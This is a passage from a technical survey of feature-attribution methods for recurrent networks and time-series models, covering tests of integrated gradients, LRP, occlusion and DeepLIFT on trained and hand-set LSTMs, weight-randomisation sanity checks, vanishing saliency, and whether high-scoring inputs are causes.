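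In their second test, Poerner and colleagues left the input unchanged. A network reads the start of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. The highest-scoring word should be the subject, "link". They ran this test on about 1.4 million predictions that the network got right.

The table shows how often each method's top-scoring word was right for an LSTM. The middle column gives results from a smaller comparison with words that people had marked as relevant in newsgroup posts.

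| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Words marked by people | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |
| Plain gradient (length) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
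| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LRP-all | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, which runs the network on thousands of short extracts from the text and fits a linear model to the results. LIMSSE was the best method on the documents, but on verbs it did no better than always choosing the last word. Its extracts are at most six words long, so it can't detect that a verb depends on a noun further back. LRP-all and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tasks and networks.

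IG's weakness was partly specific to the LSTM. On a gated recurrent unit (GRU), it found the subject as often as LRP-all did (0.90 for both) and did nearly as well on the newsgroup hybrids (0.81 compared with 0.82). Poerner and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 points and suspect that the LSTM needed more.

The answers in these tests aren't perfect either. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural. People also aren't a reliable standard for what a network uses. The surname Kolstad appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts. A network could easily learn it as a sign of electronics, but the human annotator didn't mark it. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures.

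Another test used about 20,000 sentences for which a network predicted the wrong verb form. The highest-scoring word should be a noun that matches the wrong form, since such a noun may have caused the error. On the LSTM, LRP-all ranked a matching noun first 52% of the time and cell decomposition 57%, compared with 12% for a random word. For the remaining sentences, we can't tell whether the scores were wrong or something other than a matching noun caused the error.

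### LSTMs with hand-set weights

Hao removes this ambiguity by choosing every weight of the LSTM. In the main task, the network reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d. It should answer "true" if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, even with other letters in between. Hao built two LSTMs that solve this task perfectly but compute the answer differently.

The counter network has seven memory cells. Four count the letters seen so far, and the other three count each b, c or d that completes one of the pairs. When a b arrives, for example, an input gate lets the fifth cell count it only if the first cell has already counted an a. The output depends on the last three cells.

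The automaton network moves between a fixed set of states, such as "have seen an a but no pair yet", instead of counting. It has one memory cell for each combination of state and latest letter. The forget gates erase the whole memory at every step, so the previous state affects the new memory only through the input gates, which let the new letter into the cell for the correct next state.

In the string aacb, both a's and the b matter, and the c doesn't. On the counter network, LRP-all scores only the b, because the a's act through an input gate. The same thing happened to the moneybag. Occlusion and gradient times input also give the a's zero, but because either a is enough, so removing just one changes nothing.

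On the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP-all give credit only to the last letter, because earlier letters act through gates that are so firmly open or shut that their derivatives vanish. The IG scores follow no obvious pattern. Occlusion credits the second a, the c and the b, because replacing a letter with zeros empties the memory and the automaton starts again from the next letter. Zeroing the first a leaves acb, which still contains a pair, so the first a scores nothing. Zeroing the c leaves only b, which changes the answer, so the c gets a score even though it is irrelevant.

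Hao then ran a deletion test on 100 random strings, repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring letter and recomputing the scores until each string contained no more pairs. Any string of letters is a valid input, so this is a rare case in which deletion doesn't produce an unnatural input. The figures are the average percentage of the string that Hao had to delete, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
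|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| IG | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |

IG is close to perfect on one network and close to random on the other, although the two networks classify every string identically. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the networks behave differently on faded letters. Someone who tested IG on a trained LSTM that happened to count would trust IG far too much.

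Different methods did best on the other two hand-set networks. One network checks whether a string has more a's than b's, and only gradient times input and IG gave the expected scores for it throughout. The other reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next, using its memory as a stack of unclosed brackets. All the gradient methods, including IG, gave every input a score of zero because the units that write to the top of the stack have zero gradient. Occlusion found the matching bracket only sometimes. LRP-all found it whenever there was one, and gave smaller scores to the other unclosed brackets, which enter the network's calculation with smaller weights.

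LRP-all fails in a different way on the network that compares the number of a's and b's. In the string aabba, each a adds to a memory cell and each b subtracts from it, so the first four letters cancel and the last a leaves the count at one. Each a should get a positive score and each b a negative one. But the cell holds almost nothing after four letters, and LRP divides relevance in proportion to content, so almost no relevance reaches those letters and they score about zero. The sum of the scores is still right, so checking conservation wouldn't reveal the problem.

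How often this happens depends on how close the gates are to 1. Gates slightly below 1 leave a small remainder in the cell, and LRP can use the remainder to divide the relevance. Hao tested different gate values on 1,000 strings, each of which had at least one such balanced beginning:

| Gate value | Average remainder (size) | Correct classifications | Balanced beginnings left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
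| 0.982 | 0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.998 | 0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.9991 | 0.0005 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 0.99995 | 0.00002 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 0.999994 | 0.000003 | 100% | 99.8% |

The heatmaps go blank as the network gets better at its task. The stabiliser probably contributes, because Hao set it to 0.001, which is larger than the remainder in the last three rows.

However, training rarely produces gates this extreme, and the automaton is a strange way to use an LSTM. Hao cites evidence that trained LSTMs do learn to count in their memory cells, so the counter network, on which most methods did better, is the more realistic of the two. Hao also takes the right answers from the task, so someone who wants to know what the counting cells contain could defend LRP-all's zero for the first letter of a pair. Still, we usually don't know what kind of computation a trained network has learned, so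 we don't know which of these results applies to it.

### Recent tests on time series

Much of the work since 2025 concerns the tests themselves. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines whether the result of a deletion test depends on the class of the series. For example, suppose a network distinguishes series with a spike from series that are flat at zero, and the test replaces values with zero. Removing the spike makes the series flat, so the prediction flips. But zeroing any part of a flat series changes nothing, so the prediction stays the same however good the scores are.

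*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions* (2025) tests this on synthetic series in which the relevant moments are known. Methods often did better in the deletion test on the class where their scores matched the known moments less well. Averaging over classes would hide this.

One remedy for unnatural inputs is to retrain the network on masked data. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-scoring time points, masks the rest in both the training and test data, and retrains networks with four architectures. The masked test series then resemble the data the new networks were trained on. But the new networks' accuracy measures how much information the chosen points contain, which may differ from the information the original network used.

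Other choices can unintentionally favour some methods. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tests scores for a user's past interactions and represents a missing interaction by zeros, both when it computes the scores and when it evaluates them. This is consistent, but it favours methods that also represent absence by zeros. The benchmark also combines the scores at each step into a single number, the length of their vector. This makes every step's score positive, so readers can't distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, and completeness is lost.

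Synthetic data with known answers is becoming easier to produce, for example with the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026), and it lets researchers check separately whether a method finds the right moment and the right variable. But a network trained on such data may still not learn the right answer. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells in which they knew exactly which of 128 genes control which others. They trained a transformer to predict the effect of disturbing one gene, then compared its LRP scores with the true connections. The model's predictions usually identified the disturbed gene, but its error over all genes was larger than if it had always predicted the average disturbed cell (0.855 compared with 0.606). If the scores miss a connection, then, the model may not have learned it. The study's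 conclusions also depended strongly on the baseline and on which reference the scores were compared with.

Some recent tests do include recurrent networks. Kim and colleagues used an LSTM, and their results depended heavily on the value that replaced deleted measurements. Nobody knows the right scores for real patients, so Jang and colleagues also compared the heatmaps for their intensive-care GRU with medical knowledge. TIMING, IG and DeepLIFT all highlighted lactate, and high lactate is strongly linked to death. This agreement makes the scores plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the GRU made its predictions.

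## Why do scores fade over time or ignore what the network learned?

A heatmap for a long sequence often gives high scores to the last few steps and almost nothing to earlier steps. This is correct if the network lost the information from the early inputs, but the network may have kept it and the method may have failed to trace its effect.

### How gradients shrink

Take a simple recurrent network with one unit, $h_t = \phi(w x_t + u h_{t-1} + b)$, and write $s_t$ for the sum inside the brackets. The effect of $x_t$ on the final output has to pass through every later state, so the chain rule gives

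$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T} \left( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} u\,\phi'(s_k) \right) w\,\phi'(s_t)$$

The slope of tanh is never above 1, so every factor in the product is smaller than 1 if $u$ lies between −1 and 1. If each factor is 0.9, 35% of the gradient is left after 10 steps, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100. In a network with many units, $u$ becomes the matrix $U$, and the gradient always shrinks if $U$ shortens every vector it multiplies.

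An LSTM has a better route. For content that stays in a memory cell, only the forget gates reduce the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial c_t} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial c_T} \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

If we ignore the routes through earlier outputs, the product of forget gates of 0.99 leaves 37% after 100 steps. The fading along the remaining route is accurate, as it is for LRP-all, whose scores contain the same product.

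In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) use a similar derivation to argue that an LSTM's scores vanish for early inputs. Their formula also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. This exaggerates the fading, because content that stays in the cell passes through them only once, at the end. Their experiments are stronger evidence for the claim than the derivation is.

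### Forgotten by the network or lost by the method?

Ismail and colleagues made sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features. In one block of each sequence, the "box", they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box came early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100). They scored inputs by the size of the plain gradient, which they took to represent gradient-based methods.

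The table shows how well the scores overlap with the signal, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM that takes the maximum of its outputs over time | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with attention over its outputs | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
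| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The overlap measure compares the scores with the absolute values of the whole input, including noise, so even a perfect heatmap would fall short of 1. It also counts correctly placed scores as misses if they are very small. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing networks.

The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, barely better than guessing, so it hadn't learned to use the early box. A score of zero for that box is therefore correct. Yet Ismail and colleagues use a heatmap from this task to introduce the problem.

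The middle box is better evidence because everything outside it is noise. A network with 98.6% accuracy must therefore have used the box, but the gradients failed to show this. The same is true of the LSTM that takes a maximum over time, which solved all three tasks.

One way to check near-zero early scores on real data is to replace the early part of a sequence with the early part of a sequence from another class. If the prediction hardly ever changes, the network doesn't use the early part. If the prediction changes, the saliency method has missed the early part's effect. However, the join between the two parts may be unnatural, which could itself change the prediction.

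Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, gives the LSTM access to all earlier inputs at every step. In place of $x_t$, the cell receives

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big)$$

where $X_t$ contains all inputs up to step $t$ and each row of $A_t$ contains weights that sum to 1. The gradient can then go from the last step to any input directly, without passing through the states in between.

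This changes the network rather than the method, so it doesn't help explain an LSTM already in use. It can also reduce accuracy. When the position of the box varied between sequences, the new network classified 77.6% of them correctly, compared with 100% for the LSTM with attention over its outputs and 49.1% for the plain LSTM.

Ismail and colleagues also trained networks to tell from brain scans which task a person was performing. Each scan covered a period of work followed by a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so high scores should fall in the work period. But more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring inputs came from the rest period.

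Removing the 10% of inputs with the highest gradient scores in the plain LSTM lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing the inputs that scored highest in the network with input-cell attention lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%. So the plain LSTM did use earlier inputs that its own gradients scored too low.

### The right time step but the wrong feature

A method can also identify the right time step but the wrong feature. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested this on sequences of 50 steps and 50 features. It combined ten arrangements of the informative values with seven kinds of background series to make 70 datasets. In some, the block of informative values moved around, and in others, fewer than 5% of the values were informative.

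Ismail and colleagues compared ten methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and occlusion, but not LRP. They tested these on an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters all along the sequence. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for poor saliency scores. In the deletion tests, they replaced deleted values with new samples from the original background to keep the inputs realistic.

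The methods usually found the informative time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to almost every feature, informative or not. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. On the LSTM, deleting the top-scoring values reduced accuracy about as quickly as deleting random values.

The problem largely disappeared when the data had only one of the two dimensions. Scores were accurate when the researchers rearranged a series into a single feature over many steps, or gave the whole series to an image network as one picture. They did not identify the exact mathematical cause.

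Shared weights are probably part of the cause in recurrent networks. In the one-unit network with several features, the gradient for feature $d$ at step $t$ is $w_d$ times a number shared by every feature at that step. If $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, the first feature scores twice as high as the second at every step, even where only the second carries a signal. More units allow more varied patterns, but all the features at a step still share the same backpropagated gradient. In this small example, the gradient correctly measures the network's greater sensitivity to the first feature, but it doesn't show where the signal was.

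The remedy in the benchmark, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any method and handles time and features separately:

1. Mask all the features at step $t$, recompute the whole heatmap and add up the absolute changes in the scores. This gives a time score, $\Delta_t$.
2. If $\Delta_t$ is above a threshold, mask each feature in turn and add up the changes in the same way. This gives a feature score, $\Delta_{t,d}$.
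3. Multiply the two scores to get $\Delta_t\,\Delta_{t,d}$.

Ismail and colleagues measured the plain gradient on the temporal convolutional network by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is highest when a method finds all the informative values and nothing else. The area rose from 0.331 to 0.399 for a box in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving box. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines, scored 0.344 and 0.288. The heatmaps also looked better for the other networks, including the LSTM.

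Rescaling takes a lot of computation. With 50 steps and 50 features, it may have to run the underlying method 2,550 times. If only the top tenth of the steps pass the threshold, it needs only 300 runs, and a simpler version that masks each step and each feature once needs 100. The rescaled scores are also never negative and no longer sum to the output, so they can't serve as shares of a return, although they may still make a better heatmap.

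### Saturated gates

A gate $\sigma(v)$ has the slope $\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 when the gate is half open, 0.007 when the gate is at 0.993 or 0.007, and 0.00005 at $v = 10$. A gate that is firmly open or shut may determine the whole output, yet a tiny change to its inputs barely changes the gate. The plain gradient therefore gives those inputs almost no score, which is how the earlier letters lost their credit in Hao's automaton network.

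This is awkward for long sequences, because the gates that best prevent fading are the ones whose own inputs the gradient overlooks.

IG can avoid the problem, but only with enough points on its path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both IG with few points and the plain gradient among methods that can miss important features because of saturation.

Another option is to keep the network out of the flat regions of its squashing functions. *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin* (Wehner, Powlesland et al., 2022) studies an LSTM that predicts whether a car on a German motorway will change lanes within the next 2.5 seconds. The LSTM uses layer normalisation, which takes the sums entering a layer's squashing functions, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

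Suppose three gates receive sums of 8, 10 and 12. All three are almost fully open, and their slopes are below 0.0004. Before the learned scale and shift, normalisation turns the sums into about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, which raises the slopes to between 0.18 and 0.25.

The network reads four snapshots of the car and its six nearest neighbours, 196 numbers in all. Wehner and colleagues grouped these into larger features, such as one vehicle's position, and removed the highest-scoring groups one by one in 2,315 examples. Accuracy fell faster when the groups were ranked by IG than by LRP, so IG was the more faithful method in this test. They chose LRP for live use because it was 10.47 times faster on average and its faithfulness was close enough to IG's.

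IG had done worse than LRP-all on Poerner and colleagues' LSTM. Wehner and colleagues attribute the reversal to normalisation, which moves the sums fed into sigmoid and tanh towards the range where those functions still have a useful slope. This is plausible, but they don't report the same test on the LSTM without normalisation. The sequences also have only four steps, so gradients have few steps over which to fade.

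The result also depends on how LRP handles the normalisation. When relevance passed through the normalisation unchanged, LRP did worse than random removal after nine deletions. A new rule that accounts for the subtracted mean did much better. Some of IG's lead may therefore come from how LRP handles normalisation rather than how it handles the LSTM.

### Randomising the weights

Scores can also fail to reflect what the network has learned. An edge detector marks the outlines in a photo without using any network, and its output can look much like a heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain anything the network learned.

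They ran the test on image networks. The plain gradient passed, but the heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. The plain gradient's heatmaps again changed substantially.

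With IG and gradient times input, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signs of the scores changed. When the comparison kept the signs, the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights. People who look only at the brightness of a heatmap could easily miss the sign changes.

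### LRP rules that keep only positive relevance

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that several versions of LRP fail the test and explains why. A common rule for image networks passes relevance only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

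A network with two units per layer shows the effect. Suppose that at every layer, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, the split after one layer is 70 to 30. If it starts in the second, the split is 40 to 60. After five layers, the splits are 57.2 to 42.8 and 57.0 to 43.0, so it hardly matters where the relevance started.

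For a photo of a cat and a dog, this rule gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Gradients and IG also avoid it.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why the resulting heatmaps still look sensible. It proves that in a wide random network with one hidden layer, rules that filter out negative terms approximately reproduce the input, so the heatmap of an untrained network looks like the picture.

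LRP for LSTMs usually uses the epsilon rule, which, unlike positive-only rules, keeps negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues count this rule among those that don't converge. They expect positive-only rules to converge on unrolled recurrent networks too, but leave measuring this in LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs) to later work.

Long sequences may do less harm here than many layers. The proof requires relevance to mix between units, and it excludes matrices with orthogonal columns. Under LRP-all, relevance that travels through earlier outputs does mix, but relevance that stays in one memory cell never mixes with relevance from other cells. The matrix for relevance that stays in its cell is therefore diagonal, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

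### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the task. In a picture of a single digit on an empty background, the heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. Similar heatmaps for the two networks then don't show that the method ignores the weights.

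They built tasks without this problem, such as pairs of photos in which only one photo determines the label. The trained network's heatmaps highlighted the relevant photo, while the untrained network's heatmaps covered both. Even guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, showed this difference.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Some of them helped develop LRP, one of the methods that had done badly on it, but readers can check their arguments independently.

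One argument is that the test favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients in deep networks. Heatmaps score better the more they change, and random noise changes completely every time, so a useless method gets close to the best possible score.

Randomising the weights from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers discard part of the image, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful heatmap should still leave it out. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

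Randomising one layer barely changes the outputs of some networks. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, an image network with connections that skip layers, its outputs remained closely correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar too. In deletion tests, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG, contrary to the ranking from randomisation tests.

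Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have any effect on the scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it this way, as one of several diagnostics, and reports that the scores from one of its own LRP variants barely changed when the weights in the last three layers of an image network were randomized.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) shows that the ranking of methods may mean little. With all weights random, the epsilon rule kept more of the original pixel ranking than any other method on one image network, with a similarity of 0.341. On another network, its similarity was 0.250, close to that of IG.

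### What researchers have checked outside image networks

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on BERT, a transformer, with sentences from film reviews. IG passed easily, because its scores became dissimilar to the originals as soon as the first layer was randomized. Each word's score is a sum over many numbers whose positive and negative parts largely cancel, so multiplying by the input leaves no visible pattern.

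The same should hold for an LSTM that reads text. It may not hold for an LSTM that reads weather records if each measurement gets its own score, because the heatmap can then keep the shape of the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports somewhat reassuring results for IG on weather data. The IG scores for random models resembled each other more than they resembled the scores for a trained graph-based model, and the trained model's scores had almost no spatial similarity to the input.

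In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) did include LSTMs with random weights. They compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and measured whether pairs that differed more in internal activity also differed more in their scores. This avoids one of Binder and colleagues' objections, since it doesn't require the scores to change when the network's activity hardly does. Gradient-based methods did best overall across their tests and the three architectures.

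In recurrent networks, unlike image networks, fading can make heatmaps from trained and untrained networks look alike even if the method responds fully to the weights. An untrained LSTM with biases of zero has forget gates of about 0.5, so less than a thousandth of any stored content is left after ten steps. Its heatmap will favour the last few steps, as will the heatmap of a trained LSTM whose gradients fade. Comparing scores only between inputs at the same distance from the end would remove this shared pattern.

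## Is an input with a high score a cause?

People who call a high-scoring input a cause may mean that it changed this network's output, that it predicts the target in the data, or that it brings about the outcome in the world. (The target is the real quantity that the network estimates.)

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which these claims come apart. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has just eaten breakfast, which also raises glucose:

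$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

Here $G$ is the glucose reading, $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. A breakfast with $C = 100$ raises the reading by 40, as much as diabetes does. A network that receives both numbers can correct for this by computing

$$F = \frac{G - 85 - 0.4\,C}{40}$$

A healthy patient with $C = 100$ has, ignoring the noise, $G = 125$. Integrated gradients (IG), with a baseline of no breakfast and a glucose reading of 85, gives the glucose reading a score of 1 and the breakfast a score of −1. The scores add up to the correct output of 0.

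| Claim | Glucose reading | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the network's output | Yes | Yes |
| It predicts diabetes on its own | Yes | No |
| It causes diabetes | No | No |

The breakfast's score accurately reflects the network's calculation, but it doesn't show that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The glucose reading predicts diabetes because it is an effect of the disease.

Even the claim that breakfast affects the network's output needs qualification. If the patient had eaten more, the glucose reading would have risen too, and the output would have stayed the same. The output would change only if someone altered the recorded breakfast without altering the recorded glucose. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to question what it means for a model to base its decision on an input.

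The breakfast is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Haufe and colleagues expect suppressors to be common in real data. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge the reading. Haufe and colleagues list plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and IG among the methods that give scores to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, 2025) reduced these scores on a benchmark by transforming the weights of a local linear approximation. The scores need this extra step because suppressors can't be identified from the network alone.

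### What evidence each claim needs

Anyone with access to the network can test a claim about its output by changing the input and running the network again. Testing a claim about the data also requires the real outcomes. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes between an input that predicts the target on its own and one that adds information about the target to what the other inputs provide. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin predicts the target on its own, but together they determine it. To check whether an input adds information, researchers can train a second network without it and compare the two networks' errors on new data.

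Showing that an input causes an outcome in the world requires an experiment that assigns the input at random, or enough knowledge of the causal structure to rule out other explanations. Raskutti and colleagues prove that under random assignment, an input has a causal effect exactly when it is statistically related to the outcome, provided the experiment covers all the values of interest.

Attribution scores are calculated from the network, the input and usually a baseline, but not the real outcome, so they are at most evidence about what drives the network's prediction. They can still suggest hypotheses about what causes the outcome, because training fits the network to real data. But an input with a high score could equally be a cause of the outcome, an effect of it or a suppressor. This matters more when the scores are used as rewards, because an agent may learn to produce something that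 accompanies success without causing it.

A low score doesn't rule out a cause either. Rain wets the soil, and wet soil sends water into the river. A network given a perfect measurement of soil moisture may not need the rainfall record, so rain could score zero even though it caused the flood. An IG score of zero doesn't even prove that the network ignores the input, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel, as Raskutti and colleagues point out.

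### When either of two inputs is enough

Suppose a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for the network to classify it as negative. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent:

$$F = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

With both words present, $F = 1$. Removing "terrible" leaves the output at 1, so its occlusion score is 0. Its gradient is $1 - b = 0$, so gradient times input also gives 0. On the IG path from an empty review, both inputs equal $\alpha$, and

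$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

The same goes for "awful". Each of these answers fits a different notion of cause:

| Question about one of the words | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was it necessary, given the other word? | $F(1,1) - F(0,1)$ | 0 |
| Would it have been sufficient alone? | $F(1,0) - F(0,0)$ | 1 |
| What is its share of the output? | IG | ½ |

Occlusion applies the but-for test from law, under which an input counts as a cause only if the result would have been different without it. Neither word passes this test, because removing one alone leaves the output at 1. But removing both lowers it to 0, so it doesn't follow that neither word mattered. Philosophers call this situation overdetermination.

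The IG score of ½ here is the average of how much a word raises the output when it is added first (1) and when it is added second (0). This is a reasonable share of responsibility and is useful for dividing up a return, but it doesn't match the effect of adding or removing either word. For example, deleting "terrible" would not lower the output by ½. LRP also gives each word ½ if the network adds the two inputs and then squashes the sum.

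Hao's string aacb had the same problem. Either *a* was enough, so occlusion gave both a score of zero. Testing inputs in pairs would reveal such cases, but a year of daily data contains 66,430 pairs of days, and three or more days may be redundant together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of inputs instead. It argues that individual scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs.

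Redundant inputs are a separate problem. Suppose two rain gauges always give the same reading. Networks that compute $x_1$, $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ or $3x_1 - 2x_2$ make identical predictions for every real record. If both gauges read 1 and the baseline is zero, IG scores them 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2. Each pair of scores is faithful to its network, but the data can't determine which of these networks training will produce. Raskutti and colleagues use duplicated inputs like these to show that an input can affect the output even if it adds no information beyond the other inputs.

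### The average causal effect

Occlusion measures the effect of an input in one particular sequence. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, propose an average over many sequences instead. They treat the network as a causal model whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of an input, they set it to a chosen value $\alpha$, regardless of what it would otherwise have been, and let the other inputs vary as they do in the data:

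$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_i$$

The notation $do(x_i = \alpha)$ means that someone sets the input to $\alpha$ rather than observing it. The baseline is the average of the first term over all values in the input's range, with every value equally likely.

In the example with two words, let $p$ be the proportion of reviews that contain "awful". Setting $a$ gives an average output of $a + (1-a)p$. This is 1 at $a = 1$, and its average over $a$ from 0 to 1 is $(1+p)/2$. The average causal effect of "terrible" is the difference, $(1-p)/2$. If half of the reviews contain "awful", the effect is 0.25, and if 90% do, it is 0.05. So the score of a word in one review depends on how common the other word is in the rest of the data.

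Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider averaging over the other inputs an advantage. They criticize IG using the function $F = ab$ with a baseline of 2 for both inputs. When $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, $a$'s IG score is 3.5. When $b = 100$, the score is 51 although $a$ is still 3, which they call misleading. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second, so different scores seem reasonable for explaining a particular output. The average causal effect describes an input's effect in typical cases. Its scores don't have to sum to the output, a requirement Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard as irrelevant to causal effects.

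Computing the average directly would require running the network on the whole dataset for every value of every input. They instead approximate the network by a quadratic function around the inputs' means:

$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx F(\mu) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(\mu)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\mu$ contains the mean of every input except input $i$, which is fixed at $\alpha$ and so has no variance. The calculation is repeated for several values of $\alpha$, and a polynomial is fitted to the results. A quadratic approximation may be poor for gates that switch sharply between open and shut.

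In a recurrent network, an earlier input can also influence later inputs. This happens when the network's prediction for one step becomes its input at the next, as in a network that extends a flight path second by second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this case by simulation:

1. Take a training sequence up to the chosen step and set the input at that step to $\alpha$.
2. Run the network forward and use its own predictions as the later inputs.
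3. Repeat this for every training sequence.
4. Calculate the means and covariances from the simulated sequences and use them in the formula above.

The simulation includes effects that pass through later inputs. If the network doesn't reuse its outputs, the method unrolls it and treats it as a feed-forward network, using means and covariances from the original data. This treatment assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, which is often false for real-world measurements. For example, today's snowfall affects tomorrow's snow depth. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to influences between inputs and separates each input's direct effect from its indirect effect.

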